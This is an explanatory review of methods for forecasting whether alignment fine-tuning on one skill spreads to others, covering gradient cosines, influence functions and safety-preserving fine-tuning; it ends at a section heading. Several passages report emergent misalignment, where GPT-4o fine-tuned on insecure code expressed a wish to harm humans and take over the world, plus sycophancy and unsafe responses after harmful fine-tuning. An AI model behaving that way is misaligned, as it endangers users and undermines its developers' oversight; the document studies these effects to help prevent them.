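# Using gradient geometry to predict whether alignment training on one skill reaches another

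## What is being predicted and how predictions are scored

Alignment training is further training meant to make a language model safe, honest or helpful, or to give it some stated value. Developers train on a limited set of examples, but the effects often spread beyond them. AI safety researchers have only recently begun trying to predict this spread before training starts, and most direct tests date from 2026.

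Transfer is a change in a skill or value that the training data did not target. Suppose a developer trains a model on a few thousand examples of honest medical advice, with answers that admit thin evidence and report unwelcome prognoses. The model might also become more honest about code, for instance by admitting that it never ran the tests. That transfer would be welcome, but other cases are not. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training a model for empathy can make it more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) explains that values are inter-related, so changing one can shift another.

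To observe the outcome directly, the developer must train the model on each candidate dataset. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Forecasting* that this also creates the misaligned model before anyone can detect the problem. Researchers have tried to forecast the outcome from the angle between the gradients of two tasks, from estimates of how much single training examples matter, and from the overlap between a model's internal representations. A rival approach relies mostly on the training data instead of the model's internals.

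### Training, gradients and representations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Training lowers the loss, which measures how little probability the model assigns to each next word fragment of the response, averaged over the response.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the other method that matters here. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, and a frozen copy of that model serves as a reference. Write $r(y)$ for the probability that the model in training assigns to a response $y$, given the prompt, divided by the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

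$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63. It would fall by the same amount if the chosen response became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. DPO therefore trains the model to prefer one response over the other, and unlike SFT, it doesn't necessarily make the chosen response more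 likely.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a typical language model has billions of them. The gradient of a loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The task gradient is the average of this gradient over a task's examples. Training on the task moves the parameters in small steps in the opposite direction.

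A representation is the vector of internal activations that a model produces at some layer for a given text. One common tool built from representations is the persona vector, which is the difference between the average activations on responses that show a trait and on responses that show its opposite. The method that Liu and colleagues label "gradient" differentiates the loss with respect to activations, not parameters, so it is closer to the representation methods than its name suggests.

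### What one training step does to another task

The case for looking at gradients rests on one line of calculus. Let $L_A$ be the loss on honest medical advice and $L_B$ the loss on honest answers about code, with task gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$. One step of size $s$ on task A moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - s\,g_A$. For a small move, the change in $L_B$ is roughly its slope times the distance moved:

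$$L_B(\theta - s\,g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -s\,(g_A \cdot g_B)$$

The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ comes from multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If it is positive, a step on A lowers the loss on B, and if it is negative, the step raises it. This is an approximation, and its error shrinks with the square of the step size. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a method on it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. The approximation is still the standard account, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same sign rule.

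Suppose a toy model has two parameters, with $g_A = (3, 4)$ and $g_B = (4, -2)$. The dot product is $12 - 8 = 4$, so at $s = 0.01$ the rule predicts that B's loss falls by 0.04. The first parameter moves by -0.03, which lowers B's loss by 0.12, but the second moves by -0.04, which raises it by 0.08. A's loss falls by 0.25 in the same step, about six times as much as B's.

The gradient cosine is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. The lengths here are 5 and about 4.47, so the cosine is about 0.18, an angle of about 80 degrees. Doubling $g_B$ to $(8, -4)$ doubles the predicted fall in B's loss to 0.08 but leaves the cosine unchanged, because the cosine depends only on the gradients' directions.

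Ignoring gradient size can help. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to pick fine-tuning examples for a target skill, and found that dot products favour short examples because long responses have small gradients. For a set of hard reasoning tasks, examples picked by dot product had an average length of 19 and led to a score of 37.4, below the 38.9 from random picks. Picking by cosine raised the average length to 101 and the score to 41.5. Cosine is still a common measure, and *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) uses it for every data representation it compares. However, a cosine alone cannot be used to predict how large any change will be.

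Pruthi and colleagues tested the rule on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For 100 test images, they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step and found a correlation of 0.978. This strongly supports the rule for a single step, but it is much weaker support for a forecast over a whole fine-tuning run, because the gradients change as the parameters move.

The optimizer also matters. Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, which rescales the step separately for each parameter. On its first step, Adam uses little more than the sign of each gradient entry and moves every parameter by about $s$. In the toy model, an Adam step on A lowers B's loss by 0.02 instead of 0.04, and an Adam step on B raises A's loss by 0.01 even though the dot product is positive. The plain rule gives the same answer in both directions, so it can get the sign wrong for one of them.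 Xia and colleagues deal with this by replacing the training example's gradient with Adam's actual update.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of behavior. Xia and colleagues found that lower loss on held-out examples did not always bring higher accuracy. The problem is probably worse for honesty. The SFT loss on honest coding answers can fall because the model has learned their formatting, even if it has not become more honest. A DPO loss on pairs of honest and dishonest answers to the same coding question should cancel much of what the two answers share, which makes it a better, though still indirect, measure of honesty.

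### Emergent misalignment, the usual test case

Much of the evidence on unwanted transfer comes from emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, expressed a willingness to harm humans and a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not. Almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little, so the effect of the flaw has to be measured as the difference between the two models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that, in the original study, presenting the same vulnerable code as educational removed most of the effect. This suggests that the misbehaviour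 spreads more because of the apparent intent behind the code than because of the code itself. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

### Three questions and their scores

A forecast about the medical-honesty model could concern any of three questions: which training example mattered, which of several behaviours will change most, or whether and how far one particular behaviour, such as honesty about code, will change. Success on one question is weak evidence of success on the others, and each is scored differently.

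**Which example mattered.** The natural way to check whether a training example mattered is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. But Pruthi and colleagues point out that if the dataset holds near-copies of an example, deleting one of them may change nothing even though the copies together had a large effect. Researchers therefore often remove many examples at once. The standard test of this kind is the linear datamodeling score, which Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) try to make more efficient in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. An evaluator draws many random subsets of the training data and retrains a model on each, ideally several times with different random seeds. The method being tested assigns a number to every training example, and its prediction for a subset is the sum of the numbers in that subset. The score is the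 Spearman correlation (how well one ranking matches another, from -1 to 1) between predicted and actual outcomes, averaged over test queries.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it also adds noise that lowers the score. Vary and colleagues show that, for the ordinary linear correlation, this noise shrinks the true value by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$, where $R$ is the number of retrainings per subset and $\lambda$ is the ratio of training noise to real signal. They measured a typical $\lambda$ of 3.43 for a small image classifier, so a perfect predictor would score about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, a small, old language model, $\lambda$ was 0.39, and the corresponding scores are about 0.85 and 0.96. A mediocre score may therefore be due as much to too few retrainings as to a poor predictor.

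The score also ranks training subsets separately for each test query and doesn't compare behaviours. A method could therefore score very well and still not help the developer predict whether honesty about code will change more than, for example, flattery.

**Which behaviour will move most.** Spearman correlation can score a predicted ranking of behaviours directly. Suppose a predictor ranks honesty about code first, admitting uncertainty second, refusing dangerous requests third and flattery fourth, but the first two are swapped in the measured results. The correlation is 0.8, whether the largest change was forty percentage points or a tenth of a point. It would still be 0.8 if all four behaviours declined, as long as their measured order stayed the same. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that rank correlation does not measure whether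 predicted changes have the right magnitude.

The largest test of this kind uses a generalization matrix, a table whose entry $(i, j)$ records how much training on value $i$ changed adherence to value $j$. Liu and colleagues trained four open base models on one value at a time, by SFT and separately by DPO, and filled in tables of 49 trained values by 66 tested ones. Each entry is the change in adherence divided by the largest change possible in that direction. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is therefore scored as 0.5, and a drop from 0.6 to 0.3 as -0.5. They scored each predictor by correlating its similarity scores with the entries for the same pairs of values. The cosine similarity of two values is the same whichever value is trained, but the measured effects differ, so no predictor based on it can reach a correlation of 1. They put the practical ceiling at 0.89.

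The adherence test presents scenarios in which two values recommend different actions and the model must pick one. A gain for one value is a loss for its rival, so no training run could easily raise scores on all 66 values together. This makes the test better suited to measuring a model's priorities than to finding out whether it became more honest in absolute terms.

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, ranks values in one model, Olmo-3-7B, across successive training stages. The longer write-up, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, uses 43,960 queries that each pose an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A statistical model computes a score for each value from these choices, much as chess ratings are computed from match results. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Ranking values within one training stage is close to what a developer wants,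 which is to predict what a single dataset will shift. A correlation pooled over 49 training runs measures something slightly different, because a predictor can raise its score by identifying which datasets shift everything.

Chen and colleagues use a yes-or-no label for whether fine-tuning causes a failure such as sycophancy to emerge. A failure counts as having emerged if fine-tuning raises it by a statistically significant amount and by more than harmless fine-tuning does in the same model. Only about 22% of their test cases are positive, so a forecaster that always answers "no" is right about 78% of the time but never identifies a positive case.

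AUC avoids that problem. It is the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. If two positive cases get scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and three negative cases get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. But AUC still measures only ranking, so a predictor with a good AUC can give inaccurate probabilities. To assess the probabilities, Chen and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Two of their forecasters had nearly equal AUCs, 0.801 and 0.785, but very different Brier scores, 0.134 and 0.206. Forecasting the base rate of 22% for every case would score about 0.17, so the second forecaster gave worse probabilities than that constant forecast, even though it ranked the cases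 well.

Neither measure scores the size of a change. All rises above the threshold get the same label, whether small or large. Scoring size would require comparing the predicted change with the measured one in a fixed unit, such as percentage points, and a cosine can't be converted to such a unit without further calibration.

The labels used to score predictions are less reliable than they look. Schreiber and Goldstein note that in the original work on emergent misalignment, the misaligned share was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected afterwards and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. In their own replication, three open models showed the effect with one random seed but not with the other, so the same forecast would have been right for one seed and wrong for the other. The label can also depend on the prompts used for testing. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a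 GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. On the standard questions it gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, so a forecast of misalignment would have been scored as wrong. But with a system prompt that resembled the insecure-code data, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions.

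## The case for comparing the gradients of two tasks

The argument for gradients is that a forecast should start from what training would change. Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *GradientSpace* that two texts with similar meanings can push a model's parameters in opposing directions, while unrelated texts can push them the same way. The gradient measures that push directly. The argument extends the one-step rule to a whole training run, so tasks with aligned gradients should help each other and tasks with opposed gradients should interfere. The developer of the medical-honesty model could then forecast the effect on honesty in code without any training.

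### From auxiliary losses to gradient surgery

The idea predates today's language models. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, wanted to know when a second, auxiliary task would help a network learn its main one. Their rule adds the auxiliary gradient to a training step only if its cosine with the main gradient is at least zero. Their example has one parameter $\theta$, a main loss of $(\theta - 10)^2$ and an auxiliary loss of $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, raising $\theta$ lowers both losses, so the cosine is 1. At $\theta = 5$, raising $\theta$ lowers the main loss but increases the auxiliary loss, so the cosine is -1. The tasks are the same in both cases, so the cosine depends on the model's current parameters as well as on the tasks.

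Du and colleagues also trained an image classifier on pairs of categories. The cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as Siberian huskies and malamutes, than for dissimilar pairs, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, for which it was mostly negative. This suggests that the cosine tracks how related two tasks are, but it can be slow to reveal harm, which makes forecasting harder. With a dissimilar pair, training on both tasks hurt the main one from the start, yet the rule didn't block the auxiliary task until about step 15,000. Du and colleagues think noisy estimates of the cosine may partly explain the delay. They also warn that a negative cosine at one step doesn't guarantee slower learning overall.

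Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, kept both tasks and edited their gradients instead. Their method, PCGrad, treats a negative cosine as a conflict and removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\, g_B$$

Suppose $g_A = (3, 4)$ and $g_B = (2, -4)$. The dot product is -10, so a plain step on A of size 0.01 raises B's loss by about 0.1. The squared length of $g_B$ is 20, so the formula adds half of $g_B$ to $g_A$ and gives $(4, 2)$, which is perpendicular to $g_B$. A step of the same size along this gradient leaves B's loss roughly unchanged and still lowers A's loss by 0.2, compared with 0.25 with the plain step.

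Yu and colleagues report that PCGrad, which uses projection to remove the "conflicting" part of a gradient, substantially improved learning. However, *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks. PCGrad also depends heavily on doing the projections in random order, which suggests that removing that part of the gradient isn't always right.

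*Gradient Vaccine* (2020) applied similar ideas to models trained on many languages at once. Related languages tended to have more similar gradients, and this similarity correlated with the model's overall performance. But all of these methods measure gradients during training and use them to adjust the next step, so they don't need a gradient to stay informative for a whole training run, whereas a forecast does.

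### Forecasting transfer

Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, tested forecasting more directly. They trained small language models with 27 to 203 million parameters, fine-tuned a separate copy on each of 67 English grammar tasks, and measured how accuracy changed on the others. The gradient cosine between two tasks correlated at about 0.7 with the measured transfer. Shared vocabulary correlated at only about 0.16 in the largest model, so the gradients captured much more than common words. Overlap in the parameters two tasks used was also a weaker predictor than gradient direction, at 0.39.

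Weber and colleagues used pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. For each pair, they subtracted the gradient for the ungrammatical sentence from the gradient for the grammatical one, which should cancel most of what the two sentences share. They then kept only the parameters where the difference was large, about 5% of the total. DPO involves a very similar subtraction, because at the start of training its gradient is proportional to the difference between the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses. Their result is therefore more encouraging for forecasts about DPO than for forecasts about SFT.

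The conditions also suited the one-step rule unusually well. Weber and colleagues used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, computed each update on a task's entire training set, and stopped after at most 20 updates. A typical fine-tuning run takes many more steps, and those steps are much noisier.

*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves that some transfer is unavoidable under certain conditions. It defines spillover as how much a model's outputs on one population of inputs change after fine-tuning on a few examples from another. The proof uses the gradients of the model's outputs, not of its loss.

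A linear model with two parameters illustrates the idea. Its output on an input $x$ is $\theta \cdot x$, so the gradient of that output with respect to $\theta$ is $x$. If the developer fine-tunes the model to raise its output on $(1, 0)$ by 1, gradient descent raises the first parameter by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The output on $(8, 0)$ then rises by 8, while the output on $(0, 1)$ doesn't change, even though $(0, 1)$ is much closer to the training input.

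In a larger model, fitting the new examples still requires some minimum movement of the parameters. If there are few examples and the model stays close to its starting point, nearly all of this movement lies in the directions that the examples' output gradients span, which Awasthi and colleagues call the tangent space. The overlap $\gamma$ measures how strongly the outputs on the other population respond to movement in the least responsive of these directions. For a squared-error loss, the theorem gives

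$$\text{spillover} \geq c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r \rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the gap between the model's original outputs on the training examples and the new targets, $\sigma$ is the most those outputs can change per unit of parameter movement, and $c$ is a constant.

Awasthi and colleagues tested this on a linear model and on a small network with one attention layer. They created two populations of synthetic inputs and varied how many of six directions the populations shared, from none to all. After pretraining each model on both populations, they changed the labels of 32 examples from the first and fine-tuned on those examples. Average spillover onto the second population rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six in the linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the network.

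Distance between inputs was a poor predictor of spillover. When Awasthi and colleagues scaled up the second population's inputs, those inputs moved farther from the training examples, but spillover grew. This partly follows from the design, since larger inputs make a linear model's outputs more sensitive to the same parameter change. Still, it shows that distant inputs aren't necessarily safe. Penalizing parameter movement didn't prevent spillover when the overlap was large.

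The theorem would give the developer limited help. Spillover is a squared change, so it doesn't show whether the model becomes more or less honest about code. The theorem also gives only a lower bound, so a low overlap doesn't guarantee that little will change. The bound weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because the overlap depends on the least responsive direction. Awasthi and colleagues suggest their result could explain emergent misalignment, but say this still needs testing in real language models.

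### What gradients add to cheaper comparisons

Comparing gradients takes more compute than most alternatives, so it needs to provide information that they lack. One alternative that takes less compute is to compare embeddings, vectors that summarize a text's meaning. Sridharan and colleagues took 500 sentence pairs from a benchmark of semantic similarity and compared the cosine similarity of each pair's embeddings with that of their gradients in Llama-2-7B. They found little correlation between the two. The gradients were for a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that developers often train while they freeze the rest of the model.

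Sridharan and colleagues then grouped a mixture of finance, story, code and mathematics examples by gradient, trained one adapter per group, and sent each test question to the most suitable adapter. With Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 53.3% when they grouped examples by embedding. Other features of their method probably explain part of this gain, because an earlier system that also groups examples by gradient, but compresses the gradients first, scored 56.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it did slightly worse than the embedding groups, at 52.4% against 53.1%. The experiment supports the claim that examples with similar meanings don't necessarily train a model in similar ways, but it tested how to divide up data, not whether the cosine between two groups' gradients predicts transfer from one to the other.

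Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, asked which of several datasets would help most on a target, which is closer to the developer's question. At a language model's output layer, the gradient for each predicted word fragment is the product of two vectors, the activations entering the layer and the error (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer). Two tasks can therefore have identical activations and very different gradients. Sweeney's method, FisherSketch, compresses each task's output-layer gradients into a 16-kilobyte signature and compares the signatures.

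Sweeney tested FisherSketch with Llama-3.1-8B on text from 100 domains, with 24 candidate sources for each target. Sweeney measured transfer as the share of the gain from training on the target itself that training on a source could recover. FisherSketch picked the best source for 45.7% of targets, compared with 4.2% by chance, and its rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with measured transfer. But comparing activations alone picked the best source for 46.3% of targets, so including the errors in the comparison did not improve the success rate on ordinary differences between domains.

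FisherSketch's advantage appeared when Sweeney kept the prompt fixed and changed only the answer words, for example from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False". The activations just before the answer were then identical, so a method based on them did no better than chance, picking the best source 20% of the time. FisherSketch picked it 66.7% of the time. Alignment data can resemble this case, because an honest and a dishonest answer to the same prompt share all activations up to the point where the answers diverge. However, a method that averages activations over the whole response would pick up some of the difference.

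FisherSketch is weaker evidence for the gradient cosine than these numbers make it seem, because it uses the squared dot products between individual gradients from the two tasks instead of comparing the average gradients. Squaring removes the sign, so if one task's gradients were the exact reverse of another's, the two would get the same score as a pair of identical tasks. FisherSketch can find related tasks, but a high score alone doesn't show whether training on one would help or interfere with the other.

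### Conflicts with safety training

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data risk training it on harmful data. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between the gradient of the customer's task and the gradient of safety training. The cosine was 0.02 with no harmful data, -0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and -0.16 when all of it was. With a quarter harmful, it stayed negative throughout training. A cosine of -0.16 corresponds to an angle of only about 99 degrees, but it is very unlikely to be an accident, because two random directions in a space of a million dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.001.

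At each training step, SafeGrad computes the gradients for the customer's task and for safety on small batches of examples. The safety gradient comes from a loss that keeps the model's word probabilities on 100 safety examples close to those of the original model. If the two gradients conflict, SafeGrad applies PCGrad's projection to the customer's gradient only, then adds the safety gradient. At a cosine of -0.16, the conflict is slight, so the projection preserves about 97% of the step's expected progress on the customer's task.

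Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of short texts, with 5% to 25% harmful examples mixed in. After ordinary fine-tuning, an average of 49.4% of the model's responses to harmful prompts were unsafe. The SafeGrad defence reduced that average to 4.0%, compared with 11.7% for the best rival defence. Accuracy on sentiment classification fell from 94.3% to 93.7% with SafeGrad.

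The projection probably explains only part of this. With 20% of the data harmful, the unsafe share was 4.4% with Yi and colleagues' safety loss and 11.7% when they replaced it with an ordinary SFT loss. Adding a safety gradient can also help without any projection. In the two-parameter example above, a step along the sum of the original gradients, $(5, 0)$, lowers both losses. A run with the same safety gradient but no projection would separate the two effects, but Yi and colleagues' main results don't include one.

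SafeGrad's success as a correction also doesn't make the cosine a good forecast. When 5% of the data was harmful, a model given ordinary fine-tuning produced unsafe responses 34.9% of the time. Interpolating between the cosines that Yi and colleagues measured gives about zero at 5%, so a forecaster would have expected almost no conflict. SafeGrad can detect conflict more easily because it checks each batch of ten examples separately. At 5% contamination, about 40% of batches contain at least one harmful example, and the conflict may be clear in those batches even if it vanishes in the average over the dataset. The task gradient is that average, so a forecast based on it can miss a small amount of very damaging data.

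Different training data can also weaken different safety behaviours, so DualSelect, the method in *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), chooses safety examples to suit the current task. On each pass through the data, it picks safety examples with a high loss and gradients that oppose the task's. It then keeps about 90% of the task data, favouring examples whose gradients agree with those of the chosen safety examples, and adds the safety gradient to each training step.

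On safety prompts, an AI judge preferred Llama-3-8B trained with DualSelect over the same model with ordinary fine-tuning 88.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. The best alternative scored 82.2%. The attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 15.8%, and refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.1 percentage points.

An ablation by Chen, Zhang and colleagues comes closer to a test of forecasting. They kept the task examples fixed and varied only how they chose the safety examples. Choosing them once at random gave a safety score of 80.8%, choosing once by high loss gave 82.9%, and choosing once by gradient conflict gave 84.5%. Conflict measured once therefore seems to provide some information about which safety behaviours need protection. The full method, which combines loss with conflict and repeats the selection on each pass, scored 88.0%. Part of the gain probably comes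 from updating the gradients as the model changes, which a forecaster can't do before training.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, applied gradient comparison to emergent misalignment. Giordani computed gradients for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning on insecure code, on two datasets whose responses contain identical vulnerable code. Users in one dataset simply ask for code, while users in the other explain that they want insecure code for teaching or research, a framing that removes most of the misbehaviour. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while gradients from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed. The gradients thus distinguished a harmful dataset from a mostly harmless one before training.

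The apparent opposition is less informative, because Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them. If that mean covered both datasets, the subtraction could create the opposition by itself. Suppose the average gradients of the two datasets are $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. Their cosine is 0.98, so training on either would move the model in almost the same direction. Subtracting their mean, $(10, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which have a cosine of -1. Giordani also took the gradients only from the final layer's attention weights and compared two sets of coding examples. Forecasting emergent misalignment would require comparing the gradient on insecure code with the gradient on misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

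## The case for influence estimates on single training examples

A task gradient averages over a whole dataset, so it can hide a few very damaging examples. Influence estimates avoid this by scoring each example separately. For the medical-honesty model, the developer would estimate how much each piece of medical advice pushes the model towards honest or dishonest answers about code, and could then remove the worst examples before training.

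### From removing an example to a formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if one training example had been missing. They adapted influence functions, a tool from statistics, to approximate the answer using only the trained model, without retraining it for each missing example.

Suppose training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss. The average gradient there is zero, although single examples still pull in different directions. Now give one example, with gradient $g_z$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$. This adds $\epsilon g_z$ to the average gradient, and the parameters must shift until the total is zero again. A shift of $\delta$ changes the average gradient by $H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The shift must therefore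 be $\delta = -\epsilon H^{-1} g_z$. Removing the example is the same as giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Removal therefore changes the loss on a test example with gradient $g_t$ by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_t^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

If the influence estimate is positive, the test loss rises when the example is removed, so the example was helping. Dropping $H^{-1}$ from the estimate leaves the dot product from the one-step rule.

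The Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. If the average loss rises steeply in some direction, the other examples keep a single example from moving the parameters far that way. In the earlier toy model, the gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -2)$ had a dot product of 4, so training on the first task helped the second. Suppose the average loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. Dividing the first term of the dot product by four gives $3 - 8 = -5$, so an example with the first gradient now counts as harmful to the second task. It helped only by moving the first parameter, and the other examples mostly prevent that.

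Koh and Liang saw the same effect in a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of a seven seemed to help with a test image of a seven, but many of those images turned out to be harmful once they included it. For a simple classifier of all ten digits, the predicted changes closely matched the results of retraining.

The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. Neither is usually true of language models. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, since it has an entry for every pair of parameters. Practical methods approximate it and add a constant to its diagonal (damping) so that they can invert it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to estimate influence in models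 with up to 52 billion parameters.

### Following the training run

TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, doesn't need a Hessian. It follows the loss on a test example through training and credits each change to the training example used at that step. By the one-step rule, each contribution is roughly the step size times a dot product. Computing this at every step is impractical, so TracIn uses $k$ saved checkpoints, with parameters $\theta_i$ and step sizes $s_i$:

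$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\; g_z(\theta_i)\cdot g_t(\theta_i)$$

An example can thus help early in training and hurt later. The accuracy of an influence estimate also depends on which checkpoints are used. In a digit classifier, the estimate from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the full step-by-step calculation better than the estimate from the final checkpoint, where gradients had become small.

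Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on an image classifier trained with wrong labels on 10% of its images. A mislabelled image should have a strong influence on its own loss, because few other images support its label. When they ranked the images by this self-influence, the top 20% contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. When they ranked them using influence functions instead, the top 20% contained less than half of the mislabelled images.

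They also point out that the formula can score an example that was never in the training data. The score estimates the effect the example would have had at those checkpoints, which is close to what a forecast requires. But before training, the developer has only the starting model as a checkpoint, so the sum reduces to a single dot product.

LESS adapts TracIn to choosing fine-tuning data, with the changes for gradient length and Adam described earlier. Xia and colleagues kept the 5% of examples that scored highest for a target task. Training on these beat training on a random 5% by 2 to 5 points across all the models and benchmarks tested, and often beat training on the full dataset. The selected examples also worked for training models other than the one used to compute the gradients. Rival methods mostly picked examples on similar topics, while LESS was better at picking examples that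 needed the same kind of reasoning. This is good evidence that gradients can be used to find data that teaches a chosen skill, but not that they can be used to find unwanted side effects.

### Preference pairs

The same approach works for DPO. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, derived the formula, leaving out the Hessian. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Let $m$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which grows as the model comes to favour the chosen response, and let $c = \beta(1 - \sigma(m))$. The influence of one training pair on $N$ validation pairs is

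$$c\,(g_w - g_l)\cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\big(g_w^{(i)} - g_l^{(i)}\big)$$

A pair scores highly if the difference between its two gradients points the same way as the average difference in the validation pairs. The weight $c$ is larger for pairs that the model still gets wrong, and is about seven times as large at $m = -2$ as at $m = 2$.

A training example with a high influence score isn't necessarily a good one. Zhang and colleagues trained two small models with DPO on 5,000 pairs. At several checkpoints they split the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately. The middle third worked best. The lowest third raised the loss on held-out pairs, while the highest third first lowered it and then raised it, apparently because the model overfit to a small number of pairs. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly due to the validation pairs, which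 reflect subjective judgments and only roughly what people prefer. They also found that a pair could help one model and harm another.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a more favourable result on two flaws in preference data, biases towards long answers and towards sycophantic ones. Influence functions detected both accurately with as few as 50 validation examples. Language models asked to find the same flaws struggled, even with up to 50 worked examples in the prompt.

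### Scoring a million examples

Zhang and colleagues needed about ten hours on one GPU to score 5,000 pairs with a model of about a billion parameters. At that rate, scoring a million examples would take more than 80 days. Storage is also a problem, because each uncompressed gradient can have billions of entries.

Random projection shrinks the gradients. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient for one example is a table of 16.8 million numbers. As at the output layer, the computer builds this table from a list of activations and a list of errors for each word fragment. Multiplying each list by a fixed random matrix reduces it to, say, 32 numbers. The computer can then build a table of only $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries from the short lists, without ever building the full one. Dot products between the compressed gradients are correct on average, although each has some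 random error.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients further. It approximates the small table by the product of one column $u$ and one row $v$, which reduces 1,024 numbers to 64. The dot product of two such tables is $(u \cdot u')(v \cdot v')$, so the computer can compare examples without rebuilding the tables. On models with up to 70 billion parameters and datasets of up to 3.8 million examples, LoRIF needed up to 20 times less storage than an earlier method and was at least as accurate.

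In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) simplified this into a method called SimpleLoRIF, which processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They compute gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, which saves most of the backward pass. They also drop the Hessian correction, arguing that it is unnecessary because they only need to rank examples. The toy example above shows that the correction can change a ranking, so experiments need to test whether it matters for safety data.

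### Finding the examples behind a loss of safety

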